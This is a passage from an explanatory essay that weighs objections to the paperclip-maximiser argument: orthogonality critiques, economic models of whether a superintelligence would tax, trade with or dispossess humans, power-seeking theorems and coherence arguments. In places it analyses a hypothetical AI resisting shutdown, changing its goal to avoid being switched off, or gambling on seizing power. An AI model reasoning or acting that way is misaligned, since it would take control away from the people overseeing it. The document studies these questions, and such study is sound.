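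In these cases, acting as if its goal had changed may not be enough for the machine, because the other side can read the goal at least partly and responds to the goal itself. Miller and colleagues think a machine will usually change its goal only if other agents can observe it in this way and the machine cares how they treat it. A machine that quickly became the most powerful agent around would probably leave its goal alone.

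Changing a goal for good reasons can still end badly by the original standard. In another of their examples, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each adopts a goal that weights paperclips and thumbtacks equally. A powerful machine that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its goal. By their shared standard, the extra thumbtacks from peace outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. After two changes that were each sensible at the time, the former paperclip maximiser wants to rid the universe of paperclips.

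It could have protected itself by making its new goal forbid any later change that would be a loss by the old goal's standard. Similarly, the thumbtack maximiser might not trust an ally that could easily stop valuing thumbtacks at its next change of goal.

Competition could take this process much further. An earlier draft, *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, describes a scenario in which many machines with the same technology compete for barely enough resources to survive. Each does better if it devotes more of its utility function to being a reliable ally or a dangerous enemy. If they can't agree to limit this, any machine that keeps more of its original goal than its neighbours will die. The survivors could end up with nearly the same utility function, in which paperclips have only a tiny weight.

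Miller and colleagues present these cases as counterexamples to a strong form of the thesis, but they use "strong" differently from Yudkowsky. Their strong form says that more or less any combination of intelligence and final goal is possible in *any* environment, while their weak form requires only that each combination be possible in some environment. The examples are good evidence against this strong form, since a paperclip maximiser among powerful agents that can read its mind may not remain one. The weak form is unaffected, because the same machine could keep its goal if it had no serious rivals.

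They also do little to weaken either of Yudkowsky's forms of the thesis. The machine gives up paperclips because of what other agents will do to it, not because wanting them makes it think badly. The same agents could force a machine with kind goals to give up kindness. This may be why Miller and colleagues say that nothing in their analysis weakens the arguments about AI risk.

The examples don't revive the consumption objection either. The programmers change the machine's goal because they can switch it off. Customers who stopped buying paperclips would have no such power over a machine that could get its steel without their money.

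### Müller and Cannon's two kinds of intelligence

Other critics think a superintelligence would reconsider its goal without outside pressure. The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the usual argument for AI risk from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. They accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

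They take "intelligence" in the premise about control to mean general intelligence, which covers the whole range of human abilities, including reflection on ethics. In the orthogonality thesis, they take it to mean instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal. An argument that switches between the two meanings is invalid, so they try using the same one throughout.

If both premises are about general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis becomes doubtful. Humans sometimes reflect on their goals and change them. Even someone raised to count grains of sand could come to think there were better things to do, and a mind that far exceeds ours in virtually all domains should be able to do the same.

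If both are about instrumental intelligence, the danger becomes doubtful. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go at a superhuman level, is harmless because it has no information about anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to take in the wider situation and work out, for instance, that it cannot win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon liken the first kind of program to a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, and the second to a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is. They ask why a program that can consider its wider situation would not also consider whether winning at Go matters.

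Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary, vastly improved Go program. People who worry about AI risk readily suppose that it will think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or of killing all humans to improve its chances, but not that it will think keeping a promise is better than breaking it. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to allow the first two thoughts and exclude the third.

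Häggström replies that a machine can consider a thought without concluding that it is true. A superintelligence can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, and because it is intelligent, it will decide that it isn't. The Go program can likewise consider whether killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. If utility means the number of games it wins, it will decide that it doesn't.

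This reply is too quick, because it turns a moral claim into a claim about Go. Häggström's better reply gives the claim a meaning that doesn't depend on the program's goal, for example that killing everyone would reduce the world's balance of pleasure over suffering. The program could then agree with the claim but answer that it cares about winning at Go. Müller and Cannon are right that the program could think about ethics, but their argument also requires it to care about its conclusions.

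Their examples don't show that it would. The general may give up a battle to win the war, but winning the war was her goal all along. She has changed her means, which a paperclip maximiser would do constantly. The person who counts sand is a better example, since people do seem to change what they want for its own sake. But that person would presumably also want company, comfort and the respect of others, and any of these could give them a reason to stop counting. A machine with one final goal has no other final goal that could give it such a reason.

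Their objection remains only as a demand for proof that a mind with every human ability could have a single fixed goal. An argument about planning does not by itself show this, and some of those abilities may depend on having many goals. Häggström's reply shows only that a mind with a single fixed goal would have no reason to give it up.

Müller and Cannon's conclusion is also less reassuring than it first appears. They accept that a highly capable instrumental AI could do very serious, perhaps catastrophic, damage. They would not call such a machine superintelligent, but it could still convert a large amount of material into paperclips.

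### Moral truths and motives

If there are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone wants, a superintelligence might discover that making paperclips is wrong and stop. Häggström calls the assumptions behind this hope the Moral Realism Tall Order: objective moral truths must exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn them, and any such agent that knows them must act on them. Philosophers dispute all three. Häggström is sceptical that all three are true together, but he thinks nobody should give that a probability of zero, and he accepts that it would defeat most of his argument.

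*The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends the idea that the machine would learn moral truths. To take over the world, it would have to know calculus, and it would surely see that a bachelor can't be married. If it can discover truths like these, which are not about physical objects, it should be able to discover moral truths too. The post also warns that being able to imagine a brilliant paperclip maximiser doesn't show that one is possible.

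The warning is fair, though the predictor-and-chooser construction gives more support than imagination alone. The comparison with mathematics is also reasonable if moral truths exist, but it doesn't cover the last part of the Tall Order. The machine uses calculus because better calculations lead to more paperclips. It might use moral knowledge in the same way, to predict what people will find outrageous, without feeling any obligation.

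Bostrom considers the possibility that anyone who fully understands a moral truth must act on it. He argues that even then, a machine could be an excellent planner without having whatever faculty full understanding requires. This reply would fail if good planning required the same faculty, but moral realism alone gives no reason to think it does.

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis, starting with the claim that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe. In a note to an online draft, he explains that he wanted people who assume a clever enough AI would find the right morality to argue for this view instead of treating it as the default. The Tall Order shows how much they would have to defend.

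A machine that obeyed the true morality also might not be safe. Häggström points out that if that morality required as much pleasure as possible, the machine would have reason to turn all available matter into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently, which would not be human brains. Bostrom once suggested a compromise in which humans keep the Milky Way and the rest of the accessible universe is used to produce pleasure. A machine that stopped making paperclips for moral reasons might still not aim to give customers what they want.

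### Values that evolved with knowledge

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, challenges the thesis without assuming any moral truths. When an animal spits out a bitter berry, its disgust is both a preference and a prediction that the berry may be poisonous. Evolution produced countless reactions like this, which direct an animal's attention to the few features of its surroundings that matter. He argues that an intelligence would lose this guidance if it separated its knowledge from its values.

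The machine would then face the frame problem, the difficulty of telling which of an action's endless consequences are relevant. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, which gives 30<sup>60</sup>, or roughly 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, possible games. Heylighen says no machine could examine them all, and the world outside chess is far more complicated. A paperclip maximiser that tried to list every obstacle to its plans would have to include rust, termites, sunspots and nesting birds. Removing one obstacle could also make another worse, as when replacing wooden parts with metal ones stops termites but adds to the rust.

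Heylighen thinks large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, avoid the problem because they learn from human writing which continuations are plausible. They absorb human values along with human knowledge, so he concludes that the thesis doesn't apply to them. If someone asks such a model to design a system that maximises paperclip production, it may suggest new materials and better machines, but it will not suggest using human flesh as a raw material, because people would not ordinarily consider that a plausible next step.

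This is a good argument against a maximiser that compares every possible plan, but a maximiser only has to choose the best of the plans it has worked out. Chess programs beat every human player without examining 10<sup>88</sup> games. AlphaZero, which Müller and Cannon mention as a superhuman game-playing system, had winning as its only goal, and it learned which moves were worth considering by playing against itself. A system can therefore learn what is relevant while pursuing a single goal.

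Heylighen could answer that chess is a small world with fixed rules. In the real world, human writing may be by far the best source of shortcuts, and a machine that learns from it will learn a lot about human values too. This is a serious reason to expect the first very capable machines to be less alien than the paperclip maximiser. It is weaker evidence about what goals they will have, because human writing also describes villains. Gemini's answer in the Hard Prompts test shows that a language model can readily produce a plan for converting the planet when asked to play the part. Heylighen partly allows for this when he says that commentaries on Bostrom's thought experiment might be an exception.

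Heylighen says that forcing a language model to maximise one thing would make it less creative and less adaptable, and so worse even at that task, though he does not claim that nobody could try. His prediction contradicts Yudkowsky's strong form of the thesis, which holds that pursuing a single goal does not make a system less able. Yudkowsky would answer that a competent maximiser will let its thoughts wander if that leads to better paperclip factories. But the machine has to become competent first, and Heylighen may be right that forcing it to concentrate on paperclips from the start is a poor way to achieve that.

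### Possible machines and likely ones

The orthogonality thesis can be true even if hardly any machine that people are likely to build would be a paperclip maximiser. In the same way, a shuffled pack of cards can come out in factory order, but nobody should expect it to. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that writers on AI risk defend the modest claim that intelligence and bad goals can go together, and then proceed as if they had shown that the two are almost unrelated. The name may add to the confusion, because many readers take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated".

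The complaint is fair when someone cites the orthogonality thesis as evidence that catastrophe is likely. Intelligence and goals could be closely related in the machines people build, because the same training produces both. A system that learned its skills from human writing might usually acquire fairly human goals, even though a different system could have the same skills without those goals.

Some combinations of goal and ability could also take fewer resources to build than others. *Orthogonality is expensive*, a post that summarises an argument by the writer Beren, describes a trade-off between general systems, which can take on any goal, and specialised ones. Full generality takes so many resources that developers may settle for less, and the resulting system's goal would then be hard to separate from its abilities.

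Häggström, following a suggestion from Armstrong, describes a range of possibilities between the orthogonality thesis and its opposite. They differ in how many goals a superintelligence could eventually settle on if it can revise its own goals. It could settle on almost any goal if the thesis is right, but on only one if the Moral Realism Tall Order is right. There might also be a moderate number of stable goals, and nobody knows whether making paperclips would be one of them. In that case, developers would have to find out which stable goals were good and start the machine close to one of those.

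Yudkowsky and his co-editors accept that the thesis has nothing to do with what researchers will want to build. They value it partly because it also implies that people *can* build a machine with good goals. A predictor and a chooser would work as well for curing patients as for making paperclips, and the thesis gives no reason to expect one machine more than the other.

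## The view that even a maximiser would hold back for its own advantage

A paperclip maximiser that keeps its goal could still leave most of the world alone if trying to take over would lead to fewer clips. Unlike the machine that rewrote its own goal to avoid being switched off, the maximisers that two economists describe restrain themselves with their goal unchanged, for reasons that don't depend on how many paperclips people want. Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that the machine could not trust the helper it would need to seize power. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that it would often gain more by taxing people or trading with them than by taking everything they have.

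### A machine that cannot trust its own helper

Gans starts from a model of an economy without law, which the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein call the jungle. Everyone in the jungle can take everything from anyone weaker. Taking uses up no resources, and the weak cannot band together. If an AI is stronger than every human and can always use more material, it ends up with everything. If it reached a point where it had enough, it would leave the rest.

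A real machine would start out weak, so Gans also accounts for the resources it would need to become strong. The machine can spend resources on technology, to make clips from more than the few metals that work today. It can also spend them on power, which might mean weapons or skill at persuasion, and each increase in power lets it take from more people. If every increase brings in more resources than it uses, the machine continues until it has everything. But each step can use only what the machine has already taken, so the first step must require no resources.

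So far the model supports the usual story, but Gans then makes two assumptions that change the result. The first is that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with narrower goals, because specialists learn faster. The second is that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in it. An AI that finds out how to turn wood into metal for clips would be a research specialist, while one that attacks and pulls down buildings for their metal would be a power specialist.

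The power specialist wants power, not clips. Once it is stronger than the machine that switched it on, it takes that machine's steel along with everyone else's, and clip production falls to zero. A superintelligent machine would foresee this and never switch it on. Research specialists are safe because they have no power and the machine can withhold resources from them. They would not create a power specialist either, because they would foresee losing their own resources to it. The machine therefore improves its factories and gets its materials through voluntary trade, and Gans concludes that its existence cannot make humans worse off.

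People usually worry about AI because it is hard to control something more capable than yourself. Gans finds this difficulty reassuring because the paperclip machine would face it too. His argument is weaker if a superintelligence could easily control a powerful AI.

Gans considers whether the machine could simply give its helper the goal of gaining power and then handing over the resources. He replies that the helper would have no reason to exist once it had finished. If it thought anyone might need it again, it would not switch itself off, and if it thought it might need more power, it would keep accumulating it with resources that could have become clips.

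This is plausible for a badly designed helper, but the machine has advantages that human engineers lack. Its goal, "more paperclips", is short, whereas people find it very hard to write down everything they value. If the goal is a separate piece of the machine's code, the machine can copy that piece into the helper. If training has spread the goal through a large network, the machine could still copy the whole network and let the copy conquer, although Gans might answer that the copy would have to change as it learned to do so.

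The machine might become more powerful without a helper while keeping its goal, and Gans says his paper cannot settle whether that is possible. In his VoxEU column, he accepts that the catastrophe could follow if AIs can "just do it", and warns that somebody might build an AI whose goal is power from the start. His argument does not rule out that danger.

### A tiny chance of an enormous number of clips

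Even if the machine does need a helper, Gans's result depends on the helper being certain to turn on it. In the Digitopoly blog post *Can a superintelligence self-regulate and not destroy us?*, he says the machine would have to be completely certain of staying in control before it took the risk. But an agent that maximises expected utility would take the risk whenever doing so had higher expected utility than holding back, even if it might lose control.

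Suppose the machine can make a billion clips for sure if it holds back. If it switches on a power specialist, it has a one-in-a-million chance of staying in control and making 10<sup>30</sup> clips, which at a gram each would weigh about half as much as Jupiter. If it loses control, it makes none.

- Hold back: 1 × 10<sup>9</sup> = 10<sup>9</sup>
- Switch on the specialist: 10<sup>−6</sup> × 10<sup>30</sup> = 10<sup>24</sup>

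If each clip counts as much as the last, the gamble is 10<sup>15</sup> times better than holding back. The machine would hold back only if its chance of success were below one in 10<sup>21</sup>.

Moderate caution would not change the decision. With the square-root utility function that earlier made a machine keep its old factory, a certain billion clips scores about 32,000 and the gamble scores a billion. A capped goal would reverse the decision, because a machine with a goal of only a million clips could get them for certain by holding back.

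Gans could reply that the machine could wait before gambling. If another century of research would raise its chance of success from one in a million to one in ten, waiting would multiply the expected number of clips by 100,000. A machine that counts clips over the lifetime of the universe loses very little by waiting that long, so his argument gives a careful maximiser a good reason to delay.

The delay might not last, though. In his own model the machine can safely switch on research specialists, and it could ask them how to control a power specialist. It would stop waiting once they had a good enough answer, or earlier if people were about to switch it off and it had little left to lose.

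### Taxing people instead of robbing them

Thompson drops the assumption that protects people in Gans's model and treats the superintelligence as strong enough to control any helpers. It gives no weight to human welfare. It needs zinc for its paperclips, and it can either buy the zinc from the people who own it or steal it. Thompson works through four situations to see when it would take everything.

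In the first case, governments can still punish theft, for example with fines or limits on electricity and computing power. The machine will buy its zinc if it believes they will carry out the punishment, and they will if punishing theft costs them less than tolerating it. If it costs more, people will tolerate some stealing, as societies already tolerate some crime.

Next, Thompson supposes that no government can punish the machine, but that several equally strong superintelligences control different territories. If the local one takes everything, people can move part of their zinc production to a rival that takes less. This threat can lead the local machine to take only part of the zinc each year, leaving people enough to make staying worthwhile. Thompson calls the result a "market for theft".

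The third situation has no such escape, because one machine dominates or the rivals have agreed to cooperate. Here Thompson borrows an idea from the economist Mancur Olson. A bandit passing through takes all he can carry, but a ruler who expects to stay has a lasting interest in what his subjects produce. If he takes everything this year, they have no reason to produce much next year.

Suppose people produce 100 units of zinc a year. The machine can take all 100, after which they produce nothing more for it, or it can take 40 a year and leave them enough to keep working. The choice depends on its discount factor, which is how much it values zinc next year compared with zinc now. With a factor of 0.9, a unit next year is worth 0.9 of a unit today, and a unit the year after is worth 0.81. An endless income of 40 a year, starting now, is worth 40 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 400, so the machine gains more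 by holding back. With a factor of 0.5, the same income is worth only 80, and the machine does better to take all 100 at once.

| Plan | Value at a discount factor of 0.9 | Value at a discount factor of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Take all 100 units once | 100 | 100 |
| Take 40 units every year | 400 | 80 |

In this example, a machine with a discount factor of 0.6 does equally well by taxing people or robbing them. A more patient machine does better by taxing them, and a less patient one by robbing them.

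Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it has no natural lifespan and can keep backups of itself. If he is right, giving an AI only short-term goals to make it safer could backfire. Some researchers hope that such an AI would have less reason to seek power or resist being shut down, but if it became powerful anyway, it would be the kind of ruler that takes everything at once. A patient AI might even commit to a fixed tax rate, because people would produce more if they trusted it not to raise the rate.

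In the last situation, the machine has only one opportunity to take anything, perhaps because many AIs have weak claims to the same zinc. Thompson adapts the economist Peter Leeson's model of bandits in late precolonial west central Africa. People produce only what they need to live on, so there is little to steal. To get more zinc, the machine has to pay people in advance to produce it.

The machine will pay for the zinc if its value, discounted for the wait, is at least as much as the machine could get by ignoring people and looking elsewhere. If the trade is worth 50 to it and ignoring people is worth 40, it pays as long as its discount factor for the wait is at least 0.8. Otherwise it leaves people alone at subsistence, poor but alive.

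Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires people to have no effective sanctions and nowhere to go, and the machine to be short-sighted. This usefully corrects the view that great power and indifference to humans are enough to make a machine take everything. But the safety it offers is modest, because in the third situation people live permanently under an autocrat that decides how much of their work to take, and they have no choices that could affect that decision.

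### Land that is worth more than its inhabitants

In Thompson's model, the machine spares people because it needs them to keep producing zinc. He assumes that if it takes everything, it will have less income in later years than if it had taxed them. This assumption is reasonable for a bandit king who has no other source of labour, but a superintelligence might take the mines and run them with robots.

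Suppose the machine can take all 100 units this year and then get 60 a year from the same land once the people are gone. At a discount factor of 0.9, this plan is worth 100 + 540 = 640, compared with 400 from taxes. At 0.5, it is worth 160, compared with 80. The machine now prefers to take everything in both cases, and the gain over taxing is larger when it is patient. Patience protected people in the original example, but it makes them less safe once the machine can use their land better than they can.

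The same problem affects trade on credit. If people refuse to mine zinc, it is still in the ground for the machine to take. The machine would leave them alone only if clearing them off the land used more resources than it would gain from the land.

Thompson replies in a footnote with an argument from comparative advantage. Even if the machine is better at mining zinc than any human, mining would take computing power that it could use for interstellar engineering or designing nanomachines. It may therefore gain more by leaving the mining to people.

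Yudkowsky explains the principle with hot dogs in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, an essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website. Two imaginary countries each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, each country still gets what it wants, but Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45. Trade saves both countries time, even though Freedonia makes both goods faster.

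Yudkowsky accepts all of this but denies that it protects anyone. Horses could still pull things after cars arrived, but it was not always profitable to buy them enough hay to live on. He also gives the example of the European colonists in America, who could have traded peacefully with Native Americans and left them their land. But the Native Americans' labour was not necessarily worth more to the colonists than the land. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Comparative advantage and AI* calls it "wildly mistaken" to say that the two groups traded little. That may be right, but Native Americans still lost most of their land, so trading with someone does not rule out taking what they own.

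The same discussion notes that the theorem assumes the alternative to trading is being left alone. Under that assumption, both sides can do at least as well by trading, but one side might do better still by killing the other and taking their property. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, another LessWrong post, illustrates this with an evil version of David Ricardo, the economist who developed the theory using trade between England and Portugal. If a dictator of England conquered Portugal, he would still want each country to do the work it was relatively good at. But a Portuguese worker who refused to take part would face death instead of being left to work for himself.

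*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* uses a numerical example to show why an AI might be tempted to take a human's energy instead of trading. A human needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while the AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the human swaps a video for two hamburgers, the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20. But if the AI took the 10,000 joules that the human spent on that video, it could make 500 videos.

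The post says that if the human could make a hundred videos a day, and the universe lasted only for that day, the AI would try to seize the energy even with one chance in fifty thousand of succeeding. That threshold is too low by the post's own figures. Seizing a day's energy would give the AI 50,000 videos, while a day of trading saves it enough energy to make about 50. If a failed attempt ended the trade, the AI would need at least one chance in a thousand. That is still very small, and an even smaller chance would be enough if people could not retaliate by ending the trade.

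Thompson's reply also assumes that, without human miners, the superintelligence would have to spend its own valuable thinking time on mining. It would more likely design a simple mining robot once and build many copies. People would then be competing with the robots, which might need less energy and space than a miner who has to eat, sleep and breathe. Thompson's argument could hold quite well until the machine had enough robots, since killing the miners before then would stop the supply of zinc, but the machine would have a reason to build them.

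Some people who favour rapid AI development argue instead that the solar system is so large that a superintelligence would have no need of the Earth. Yudkowsky replies that a superintelligence would not leave the Earth its sunlight just because the loss would be small. The Earth takes up about 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup> of the sky as seen from the Sun, so a superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose that fraction of its energy by leaving a gap for the Earth's light. The same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune would be about $77. Arnault would hardly notice losing $77, but he does not send it to everyone who would like it.

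If all the Sun's energy could make 10<sup>30</sup> clips, a paperclip maximiser that left the Earth its share would make about 4.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> fewer. That is a tiny part of the total, but a machine with a linear goal counts every clip and has no other value to weigh against the loss. Yudkowsky notes that all living human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, a small part of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A machine could therefore keep people alive by giving up very little of the Sun's energy, but it would need to care about them at least slightly to have a reason to do so.

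People could try to offer the machine something in exchange for their sunlight. Yudkowsky compares this to selling Arnault a biscuit for $77. Even if Arnault valued the biscuit at more than $77, he would have no reason to buy it at that price, because he could get the same biscuit elsewhere for much less. People would have to offer the machine something it could not make for itself using less sunlight. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if such a thing existed, and it is hard to think of an example for a machine that only makes paperclips.

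His calculation leaves out the resources the machine would use to take the sunlight, though these would be small for a machine that could already surround the Sun. Before it could do that, people might be able to sabotage its factories or build another AI to oppose it. If an attack would lose the machine enough resources, it would do better to trade, and comparative advantage would make the trade worthwhile for both sides. But people would be safe because they could defend themselves, and trade would be an extra benefit.

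Competition between machines might also protect people. In an earlier blog post, *Of Homo Economicus and Superintelligence*, Gans argues that superintelligences with different preferences would all need physical resources and would hold one another in check. He describes the likely outcome as Pareto optimal, meaning that no one could do better without someone else doing worse, and calls this "good news". But an outcome in which three machines own everything and humans own nothing could also be Pareto optimal.

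Gans partly recognises this when he says that cars were bad for horses because horses couldn't own property. He suggests protecting human property, preventing AIs from owning physical things, and having AIs enforce these rules on one another. These are sensible aims, but the rivals Thompson imagines would have to want human workers badly enough to compete for them. If they mainly wanted land, they could divide it among themselves.

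### How far power-seeking can be predicted

The machine's choice between trading and taking depends on what it would gain from more power and what it would risk to get it. If we know its goal, as with paperclips, we can at least try to work this out. Instrumental convergence is supposed to let us predict that a machine will seek power even when we don't know its goal. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) examines how much of this prediction can be proved.

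Tarsney takes power to be the ability to influence how likely different outcomes are. He imagines an agent that maximises expected utility with a randomly drawn goal, where every outcome is equally likely to be its favourite. If one option lets the agent do everything a second option would, and more, it is more likely to choose the first. If the extra ability would help with every possible goal, as more money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose the first option and will accept at least a small risk to get it.

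Few real choices are like this, because gaining one ability usually means giving up another, and which option gives more power then depends on the agent's goal. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and one option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. A second option lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to a quarter, with the other nine at a twelfth each. An agent that is happy with nine of the outcomes takes the first option, because it can rule out the one it dislikes, while an agent that is happy with only one takes the second, because its chance of getting that outcome is a quarter instead of a ninth.

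Tarsney proves more generally that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict which one an agent with an unknown goal is more likely to choose. The claim that agents seek power is therefore partly true, but in many situations we can't use it to predict what an agent will choose unless we know something about what the agent wants.

The result does not make people safe from a paperclip maximiser, because we know its goal. The maximiser resembles the agent that is satisfied with only one outcome. The billion clips it could make by holding back are almost nothing compared with 10<sup>30</sup>, so it will give up a great deal of security for a small chance of the best result.

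Tarsney also finds that the general prediction becomes stronger when an agent has a good chance of nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome it liked. Nearly every goal would then give the agent a reason to take that chance, unless its prospects were already very good or the attempt would require too great a sacrifice. The prediction is relatively uninformative in a world with many strong competitors, where even the most powerful cannot hope for anything close to absolute power and trying for it is dangerous. The restraint that Thompson expects from competition is therefore more believable among roughly equal machines than when one is far ahead.

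An agent can seek power without taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could choose the toppings. Each has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. He thinks power becomes at least partly a contest when agents want different things and will not give way. A paperclip maximiser and the owners of the world's steel would be in that position.

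He does not claim that real AI systems will have anything like random goals. Their designers might manage to give them goals that make them dislike power or use it well. But he adds that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would tend to seek power would be "more than enough to worry about".

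## The case that a superintelligence would maximise a fixed objective

Predictions about a paperclip maximiser assume that it has one objective and judges everything by it. Hardly anyone expects developers to build such a machine on purpose, so people who take the story as a serious warning need a reason to think that a superintelligence would turn out like it anyway. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro offered one in papers from 2007 and 2008, and Yudkowsky developed it. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a related case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The wiki entry *Squiggle Maximizer* treats the matter as settled and describes an artificial general intelligence as "simply an optimization process" that maximises a utility function.

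### The cost of inconsistent choices

Omohundro's argument begins with what inconsistency costs. Imagine a machine that buys metal for a factory and prefers steel to copper, copper to aluminium, and aluminium to steel. It owns a tonne of steel, and it will pay a cent to swap any metal for one it prefers. A dealer offers it three trades:

- Steel for aluminium, for one cent.
- Aluminium for copper, for one cent.
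- Copper for steel, for one cent.

The machine accepts them all. It now has the tonne of steel it started with and three cents less. Its preferences haven't changed, so a thousand more rounds would cost it $30. Philosophers call a series of trades like this a money pump.

An inconsistent machine can waste resources even when nobody is trying to exploit it. Suppose a machine runs two paperclip factories. In the first it spends 4 cents on each of the last clips it makes, while in the second it turns down chances to make more clips for 2 cents each. If it moved a dollar from the first factory to the second, it would lose 25 clips and gain 50. A machine that applied one standard to both factories would find this improvement. Companies get a similar benefit from measuring everything in money, because it lets managers who have never met compare their plans.

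Omohundro and Yudkowsky infer that, because inconsistent choices waste resources, a sufficiently advanced machine would choose as if it were maximising expected utility. Developers have good reason to remove faults that cause such waste, and a machine that could study its own choices might remove the rest. This is called a coherence argument. Coherence is the degree to which an agent's choices fit one consistent set of preferences.

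### What the theorem assumes and proves

The step from consistent preferences to expected utility relies on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It is about an agent that chooses between lotteries, meaning sets of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each. The philosopher Elliott Thornley sets out its four assumptions, or axioms, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023):

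- **Completeness:** given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence:** if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a coin toss between X and Z to a coin toss between Y and Z, and the same goes for any other odds.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then a gamble between X and Z is better than Y when the chance of X is high enough, and worse than Y when the chance of X is low enough.

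The metal buyer breaks the second axiom. By the theorem, an agent always maximises the expected value of some utility function if and only if its preferences satisfy all four axioms.

The utilities come from the agent's own choices. If a machine prefers more paperclips to fewer, we can give three million clips a utility of 1 and no clips a utility of 0. To find the utility of one million, we offer the machine a choice between a certain million and a gamble on three million or nothing, and raise the chance of winning until the machine is indifferent. That chance is the utility of a million clips. It is one in three for a machine that values every clip equally, and about 58% for one that values clips by the square root of their number. The factory example near the beginning offered both machines a 50% chance, which is why the first gambled and the second did not.

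The theorem does not restrict what an agent wants. Both machines satisfy the axioms, and so would one that wanted as few paperclips as possible, or exactly twelve.

### Agents with gaps in their preferences

Money pumps also don't appear in the theorem. Thornley complains that writers on AI risk often cite it as proof that anyone who doesn't maximise expected utility can be exploited. Proving that would take a separate argument, for each axiom, that an agent who breaks it loses out, and these arguments need further assumptions. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson attempts this in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), and thinks he has compelling arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence.

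Thornley focuses on completeness because Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms assume it. In one example, a woman can have either a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album, and she prefers neither to the other. If she were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. Quite possibly, though, she would still have no preference. Thornley calls this kind of missing preference a preferential gap, and completeness rules such gaps out.

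A gap in the woman's preferences seems to let a swindler take her money, but she can protect herself with a rule against choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Suppose she starts with the egg and a dollar and swaps them for the album, since she doesn't prefer what she has. Without the rule, she might then swap the album for the egg alone and lose a dollar for nothing. She doesn't have to make that second trade, since she doesn't prefer the egg to the album. Under the rule, she refuses it and keeps the album, because the egg alone is worse than the egg and the dollar she gave up.

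Thornley shows that the rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can work out what it would do later. An agent that didn't know which trades were coming might still lose money, but he would blame its ignorance rather than its preferences.

A machine could follow the same rule. It might prefer more paperclips to fewer but have a preferential gap between staying on and being switched off, however many clips were at stake. It could then let its owners switch it off without acting against any of its preferences.

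Defenders of the coherence argument reply that an agent with a gap is hardly different from a maximiser. Thornley accepts this for a single gap, but an agent could have any number of gaps and behave very differently. He also concedes that developers who tried to make the most powerful agent they could might well produce something close to a maximiser. But he denies that the threat of exploitation would later turn another kind of agent into one. He seems right about this, which matters to anyone who hopes to build a capable machine without a single objective.

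The philosopher Adam Bales finds a similar flaw in the argument for continuity. A machine might give up one paperclip to avoid any risk of its own destruction, whether the risk was 10% or one in a trillion. This behaviour is strange, but the machine gets a little safety in return for the paperclip, so the trade is not a guaranteed loss. According to Harris's summary of the paper, Bales also rejects the claim that we could predict what an AI would do from knowing that it maximised expected utility.

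### A utility function for any behaviour

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, uses the example of a twitching robot to explain why prediction would be so hard. The robot's motors follow a random number generator, yet it perfectly maximises a utility function that gives one point for each movement it makes, at the moment it makes it, and nothing for any other movement. The metal buyer also maximises a utility function if we suppose that it enjoys trading and considers three cents a fair price for three swaps.

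*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* sets out Shah's argument that an agent can maximise a utility function without having a goal in the ordinary sense. The premises are that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that some behaviour isn't directed at a goal.

He also shows how little the theorem can prove about danger by imagining a world where a machine could foresee everything with certainty. The machine would have no use for probabilities, and the axioms would require little more than a consistent ranking of outcomes. If it ranked steel above copper and copper above aluminium, for example, it would have to rank steel above aluminium. This doesn't imply that it would take over the world, yet the usual worries about AI, if sound, ought to apply in that world too.

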